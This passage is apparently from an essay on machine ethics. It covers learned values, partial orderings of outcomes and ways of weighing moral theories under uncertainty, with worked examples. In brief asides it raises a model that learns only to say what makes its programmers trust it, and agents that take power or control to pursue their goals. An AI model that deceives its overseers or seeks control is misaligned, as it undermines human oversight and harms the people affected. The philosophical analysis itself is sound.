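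Yudkowsky expected good behaviour on a few kinds of problem to carry over poorly to others, and these results are some evidence against that. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a model learns many human characters and outlooks from its initial training on text, and that later training brings one of them out. If so, our values can be as complex as Yudkowsky says without anyone having to write them down.

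The carry-over was uneven, though. The virtue model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest when the training examples were all about harassment. The narrow consequentialist model did worse than the virtue and duty models on misinformation, which the researchers had removed from some of the narrow training. Harmful requests are also cases where most moral theories agree, and saying one agrees with a statement isn't the same as acting on it. None of the tests examined what a model would do if it could reshape a whole society.

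Having a machine learn its values also doesn't settle which values it should have. A model that learns consequentialism from its constitution may learn to ignore whatever consequentialism leaves out. Eckersley adds that if a machine learns a complete ranking of outcomes, the impossibility theorem applies to that ranking wherever it came from, and the people who supervise the machine will make the same conflicting judgements. A learned ranking will also contain mistakes, and the harder a machine searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to find options that the ranking overrates. Yudkowsky warns that a machine that gives surprisingly good moral answers may only have learned to say what makes its programmers trust it.

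### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley thinks machines that make important decisions about people's lives should use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, instead of a utility function. His proof that at least two conditions must remain uncertain applies to any theorem in which the conditions rank outcomes in a circle, not only to the one about Small, Mixed, Equal and Large.

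He also considers a machine that gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. If n conditions can't all hold, at least one has a 1/n or greater chance of failing. This is why someone equally confident in the four claims about Small, Mixed, Equal and Large can be at most 75 per cent confident in each.

It isn't clear what a machine should do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option or do research to break the tie, but he admits none is ideal. If a hospital's computer does nothing because it can't rank the patients who need the last ventilator, somebody may die. A machine that uses probabilities could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and ask for help when none is.

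A partial ordering also protects only the values that its makers include. Suppose a machine divides the 100 units using two functions, pleasure^0.3 × knowledge^0.7 and pleasure^0.7 × knowledge^0.3, and ranks one division above another only if it scores higher on both. The machine rejects any division with less than 30 or more than 70 units of pleasure and does not rank the rest against each other. It therefore rejects giving all 100 units to pleasure, which scores zero on both functions. But if every function left out knowledge, the machine would still choose all pleasure.

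Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to take power away from others, while uncertain agents usually won't. People who doubt their own judgement seem more willing to tolerate other views. But a machine that is uncertain whether to pursue pleasure or knowledge could use extra resources to pursue either, so uncertainty about its goals may not remove its reason to take control.

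### Spreading weight over several theories

Someone who isn't sure which theory is true can weight each one by how likely she thinks it is and choose the option with the highest weighted value. Suppose she gives the average view 99 per cent and the total view 1 per cent. Ten people at welfare level 10 then score 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9, and two hundred people at level 1 score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.99, so she prefers the ten. If both populations are a million times larger, the averages stay the same but the totals are a million times higher. The scores become about 1,000,010 and 2,000,001, so she has to prefer the larger population. When populations are large enough, her choice nearly always follows the total view, even though she thinks it is almost certainly false.

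Armstrong argued that this compares numbers with no common scale. Multiplying every score on the average view by a trillion wouldn't change what the view recommends, but it would give the view far more influence in the comparison. He also imagined a theory that multiplies total welfare by the number of people. In a population of a trillion, its scores are a trillion times larger than the total view's. If larger scores were enough to make the total view win, this theory would beat the total view even if we gave the theory only a tiny weight.

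This is why Armstrong proposed scoring the worst available option 0 and the best 1 on each theory before adding the scores. In his example, the option with ten trillion people at 60 won with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, although neither the total view nor the average view ranks it first. It still wins when the total view has between 40 and about 60 per cent of the weight. Armstrong also thought that, with this method, a small weight on the value of culture would keep the total view from deciding everything.

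To stop added options from changing the winner, we could set each view's scale by the best and worst possible futures, but MacAskill and Moorhouse object to that too. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best possible future far better on a view that puts no ceiling on value. To keep that future's score at 1, we would have to give the view less than a billionth of its former influence over choices whose effects hadn't changed. It would be absurd to give a theory less weight because the universe turned out to be bigger.

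They suggest looking instead for outcomes that two theories value in the same way. They compare three views, each with a third of the weight:

| View | Best future | Happy solar system | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Limits on good and bad | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Limit on good only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

A cautious plan gives a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of the happy solar system and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. Suffering can be equally bad on the view without limits and the view that limits only good, so we can multiply the first row by 10,000 to make the worst future equally bad on both.

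| How we compare the views | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Worst future 0, best future 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Extinction 0, best future 1 | 0.53 | −333 |
| The two views agree about suffering | 167 | 1,667 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. The ambitious plan wins narrowly in the first row and easily in the third, and the cautious plan wins easily in the second. So someone who is unsure which theory is true also has to decide how to compare theories, and that decision may matter more than the weight she gives each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion, but on the methods they find most plausible, the stakes in choices between good futures are higher under the view without limits than under the others. The total view could therefore still dominate those choices, even though Armstrong was right that its large numbers don't justify this. None of these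 methods gives any weight to a value that every theory in the mixture leaves out.
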